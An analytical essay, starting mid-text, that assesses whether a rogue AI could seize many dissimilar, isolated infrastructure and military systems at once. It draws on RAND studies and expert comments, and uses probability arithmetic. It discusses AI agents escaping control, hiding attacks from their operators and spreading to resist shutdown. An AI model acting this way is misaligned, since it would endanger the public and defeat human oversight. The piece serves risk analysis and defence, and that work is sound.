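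1. The AI has access to every target before the hour comes.
2. Nobody discovers it in any of them until then.
3. It has a working payload for each kind of system, although an airliner, a satellite and a missile battery have little in common.
4. The payloads act together, even where no message can get in or out.
5. Crews and operators cannot take over by hand.
6. Recovery is slow enough for the harm to add up.

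For connected targets, preparing access in advance matters less than it used to. Schneier on Security's *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2025) suggests that attackers could look for flaws during an operation instead of months ahead, so an AI might start the hour with no access and gain it within minutes. This would not work against a target behind an air gap, where the attacker's code has to be inside before the hour begins.

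An AI intruder is quite likely to stay hidden at any one industrial site. Dragos found that fewer than one in ten industrial networks have the monitoring to notice an intruder working out how to disrupt the process (CSO Online, *State-affiliated hackers set up for critical OT attacks*, 2026). Paul Shaver of the security firm Armadin told Sabin that AI agents can already explore a network without necessarily setting off alerts. But the scenario requires the AI to stay hidden at every target. Suppose each owner has a 2% chance per month of finding the intrusion (an invented figure). One intrusion then has about a 78% chance of going unnoticed for a year, while ten independent ones have about a 9% chance of all going unnoticed that long. The first owner to find the code can also tell the others what to look for.

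Differences between targets hinder an AI less than they would a human team. Townsend reported that the models in Booz Allen's factory laboratory coped with equipment they had not seen before. But those models had a live connection to the equipment, which an attacker writing a payload for a sealed missile battery would not have.

Code on separate computers can act at the same moment by waiting for a date on each computer's own clock, as the Michelangelo virus did on 6 March 1992. But the attacker can't change the plan once the code is behind an air gap. If one owner replaces a computer in the meantime, the attacker won't know. If the attacker has to postpone, the code will still act on the old date and alert everyone else. Georgia Tech describes a real case in which somebody timed the manipulation of Venezuela's electricity controls to coincide with a military operation, but that involved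 one kind of target in one country.

The last two assumptions depend heavily on the owner. Dubber and Lazar want water and energy systems to be able to fall back on local human control, and say that many can't, largely because of cost or too much confidence in the outer defences. Where they are right, the scenario's fifth assumption already holds. Leon Panetta, a former US defence secretary, told Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity* (2026) that he fears an AI would attack the backup systems too. That would slow recovery, but the AI would also have to reach another set of systems.

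### What RAND thought an AI would need

In 2025 a scientist, an engineer and a mathematician at RAND published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. They started from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, and tried to prove themselves wrong using nuclear war, engineered diseases and deliberate heating of the climate. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) gives the four things they concluded an AI would need:

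1. The objective of causing human extinction.
2. The ability to "integrate with key cyber-physical systems", meaning computers that control physical equipment.
3. A way to keep itself running once nobody is left to maintain it.
4. Enough skill at persuasion or deception to get people's help and stay unnoticed.

Michael Vermeer, who led the work, wrote in the Scientific American article *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that the attempt would fail if any of the four were missing. He also thought someone could plausibly build an AI with all four, perhaps by accident.

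Causing extinction requires much more than causing a cascade. An AI that aimed only to paralyse a country would not need the goal of killing everyone or the ability to keep running after its maintainers died. It would still need control of physical systems and the ability to hide. RAND lists these as separate requirements and does not assume that they follow from intelligence.

Vermeer argues that even if an AI somehow launched all of the world's 12,000 or more nuclear warheads, some people would probably survive. This result concerns the damage warheads can do and is little evidence about whether an AI could launch them. A war that left a few million survivors would also hardly count as a failed attack. The study's other two results were less reassuring. The team could not rule out extinction through engineered diseases, and it found that a few hundred megatons of certain very strong greenhouse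 gases would make the earth uninhabitable.

Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* objects that an AI already in control would not need to hurry and could spend "billions of years" on its plan. This is a fair point against the view that ruling out a sudden strike rules out catastrophe. But it doesn't support the cascade scenario, which is supposed to explain how the AI takes control in the first place.

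RAND also wrote its own cascade scenario. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four exercises in which current and former officials and policy analysts played the US president's senior security advisers. In the scenario, a huge cyberattack hits driverless vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems, and kills 26 people in Los Angeles. A week later, the players learn that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack and have spread through computer systems around the world.

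The players did not ask how the agents had got in, because the exercise was about how to respond. It is useful for the gaps in preparation that they found. They doubted that the government could shut down selected systems, did not know which infrastructure to unplug first, and wanted backup systems and secure communications in place beforehand. Many thought an effective response might be nearly impossible once the agents had spread that far, but that spread was part of the script. Most of the targets in the script were also connected systems.

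### State hackers as a yardstick

Hacking groups that work for governments have the closest thing to a track record of attacking well-defended targets. Their larger operations take a great deal of labour. The SolarWinds intrusion lasted about 14 months from the first tests to its discovery. Technology executives told a US Senate hearing in 2021 that at least 1,000 engineers had worked on it, though the executives' companies had been breached, which gave them a reason to exaggerate. Even 200 engineers working full time for eight weeks would have put in 64,000 hours.

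A hundred copies of an AI, each working five times as fast as a person, could do that much work in 128 hours, or less than six days. If the copies had to hide the attack from the people running them, and could spend only one action in a hundred on it, they would need about a year and a half. On these assumptions, close supervision of the AI would slow the attack far more than halving the number of copies would.

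However, labour accounted for only part of the 14 months. The intruders also had to wait for customers to install the update, and extra copies of an AI would not have shortened that wait. An attack on an isolated site involves more waiting of this kind.

State hackers have broken into thousands of connected networks through one supplier, but no state is publicly known to have seized several different isolated systems at once. This is weaker evidence that such an attack is difficult than it seems, because states have mostly had good reasons not to try. Paul Nakasone, a former head of the US National Security Agency, told Axios that governments know the risks of attacking the United States directly. The threat of retaliation might not deter a rogue AI.

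### The case that the threat is serious anyway

Dubber and Lazar think people who worry about superintelligence are looking too far ahead. They expect governments to build AI agents that plan and carry out cyberattacks on their own. These agents would target electricity, fuel and water supplies, because threatening those gives a state the most leverage. A small country might build one to retaliate automatically if an enemy destroyed its leadership. Rivalry would push governments to deploy these agents before testing them properly, and one could escape control.

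In their account, AI tools could already do every stage of an attack in 2025 except the last, deciding what to do with the access gained. They considered that the weakest stage. Models have become much better at long tasks since then, so they are probably better at this stage now.

They argue that such an agent would be catastrophic because it could copy itself across many networks, so shutting down one data centre would not stop it. They point to the worms WannaCry and NotPetya, programs that spread by themselves in 2017 and did more than $14 billion of damage. Each was only a few hundred kilobytes and could not adapt. An agent that could read a machine's replies and change its approach would presumably get further.

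This is a good argument for taking widespread disruption seriously, and it depends on few of the six assumptions. The worms spread through connected computers running the same software, so one payload worked on all of them and nobody had to prepare access to each victim. Dubber and Lazar expect an escaped agent to have a persistent, barely visible presence across the internet. They don't claim it would seize isolated systems that differ from one another within the hour. They recommend dividing networks, keeping manual overrides and storing paper backups, which would be poor advice if software could get past every barrier.

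People with operational experience tend to expect something similar. Kevin Mandia, founder of the security firm Mandiant, told Axios that the first catastrophic AI attack would hit "a few specific targets or an industry", because nobody would use up their best weapons on everything at once. That reasoning has weakened since he gave it in February, because an AI that easily finds new flaws reduces the need to save them. Jen Easterly, former head of the US cybersecurity agency CISA, expected familiar tactics on a larger scale, with no need for new zero-days. Small Wars Journal (2026) predicts that models like Mythos will bring constant low-level interference with military networks rather than a decisive strike, so soldiers would have to use working systems that they can't fully trust.

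Panetta was less restrained than some of Axios's other experts, comparing the possible effect to several nuclear bombs paralysing a country. None of the experts gave a probability or explained how they would calculate one, so their statements are informed opinions rather than forecasts that anyone can check.

### Multiplying the chances

Simple arithmetic shows which assumptions matter most. The calculation uses the first five on the list and leaves out slow recovery, which affects how bad the harm is but not whether the attack works. It assumes that each of the five has an 80% chance of holding for a given target. All the percentages here are invented.

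| What the attacker wants | Calculation | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| One particular target | 0.8⁵ | About 33% |
| Ten particular targets, all independent | 0.33¹⁰ | About 0.001% |
| Ten particular targets that share one point of failure | 0.8⁵ | About 33% |
| Any success among 20 targets, at 10% each | 1 − 0.9²⁰ | About 88% |

The second and third rows have the same number of targets and the same 80%, but their results differ by a factor of more than 20,000 because of how the targets are linked. If all ten take automatic updates from one supplier, an attacker gets either all ten or none, depending on whether they get into the supplier.

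In the last row, the attacker is much less likely to succeed against any given target, but needs only one success, against any of them. The same attacker would have only about one chance in 140,000 of succeeding against at least half of the 20.

The outcomes of attacks on different targets can be linked even if the targets have nothing in common, because the same AI is attacking all of them. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the AI is so capable that each condition holds with 99% probability, and a 50% chance that the probability is only 61%. The average is still 80%, but the chance of success against all ten targets is now about 30%, nearly all of it from the case in which the AI is extremely capable.

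Someone who believes in cascades can therefore accept the whole list of assumptions and still think the scenario fairly likely, if they think one cause could satisfy all of them together. Great general ability could be such a cause, but it would have to influence conditions that differ from site to site, such as whether a technician visits this month or whether a crew notices something odd. The 99% figure allows for almost no bad luck of that kind.

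### Can splitting an event into stages mislead?

Anyone can make an event look unlikely by dividing it into enough stages. If each stage is assigned an 80% probability, multiplying them gives about 11% for ten stages and about 1% for twenty, even though the event is the same. Critics sometimes call this the multiple-stage fallacy.

People make this mistake for several reasons. They are reluctant to give any stage a probability of 99%, even when that is justified. They also forget that the probability of each stage should assume that the earlier stages have already happened. An AI that has got into a missile battery and stayed hidden for a year has shown considerable skill, so it is more likely to have a working payload than it seemed at the start. Finally, a list of stages usually describes only one route, so multiplying the probabilities of its stages leaves out the chance of success by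 other routes.

Dubber and Lazar make a related complaint about writing on AI risk. They say that multiplying conditional probabilities, without good evidence for how the risk would lead to harm, encourages people to think they can wait for clearer signs before acting.

The objection is sound, and it applies to any breakdown of a cyberattack into stages such as knowledge, access and delivery. One partial remedy is to adjust the probabilities whenever a stage is divided. If a stage with an 80% chance is split into two equally likely ones, each should get about 89%, so that their product is still 80%. Another partial remedy is to estimate the probability of the whole event directly, from past cases if there are any, and find out why it differs from the product of the stages.

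People at least as often make the opposite mistake of judging a detailed story more probable than a vague one, although every added detail can only make it less probable. A scenario that names an airline, a satellite and a precise hour feels more real than "something goes badly wrong with the infrastructure", but it is much less likely.

The arithmetic is more useful for finding out what an estimate depends on, mainly whether the targets share a point of failure and whether the attacker needs to compromise all of them. The 0.001% figure is not a reliable estimate of the chance of a cascade.

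### Widespread disruption and coordinated seizure

| Assumption | Disrupting connected, similar systems | Seizing isolated, dissimilar systems |
|---|---|---|
| Access beforehand | Unnecessary if the AI can break in on the day | Necessary at every site, through a person or a product |
| Staying hidden | For minutes or hours | Often for months, at every site |
| Payloads | One may work on thousands of machines | A different one for each kind of system, with little chance to test it |
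| Coordination | The AI can send new commands and correct mistakes | A preset time or trigger that the AI cannot change |
| No manual fallback | Makes things worse, but some sites will lack one anyway | Essential, because a crew that takes over ends the seizure |
| Slow recovery | Necessary for lasting harm | Less important if the attacker needs only an hour |

Disruption on a national scale is therefore possible with far fewer assumptions, and some trends are making it easier. Robert Lee, who runs Dragos, told Cyber Daily that industrial plants have become "very homogenous", with much the same digital components in a water pump as in a chemical works, so attackers can now reuse their work at other sites. The advisory on Siemens controllers warned of "cascading impacts across interconnected systems" (quoted in Greig, 2026, *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools in attacks*).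 RAND has raised the possibility that a single software update could someday put millions of robots under a hostile AI's control.

Thousands of plants may use the same controller, but an attacker still has to reach each plant separately unless something connects them, such as a supplier's update server. Many scenarios leave out this step and assume that all systems running the same software will fail together.

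The two kinds of attack can also overlap, because an AI that disrupted enough ordinary systems could prevent many isolated ones from serving their purpose, even without taking control of them.

### Questions to ask of a cascade scenario

1. Does the attacker need these particular targets, or would any do?
2. What carries the code into each one: a network connection, a product or a person?
3. How long does the attacker have to stay hidden, and in how many places?
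4. Where did the attacker test each payload, and on what?
5. What do the targets share that would let one success count as many?
6. What happens if one attack fails or goes off early?
7. Who can run each system by hand, and for how long?
8. If the scenario comes with a probability, does the figure for each stage assume that the earlier ones succeeded?
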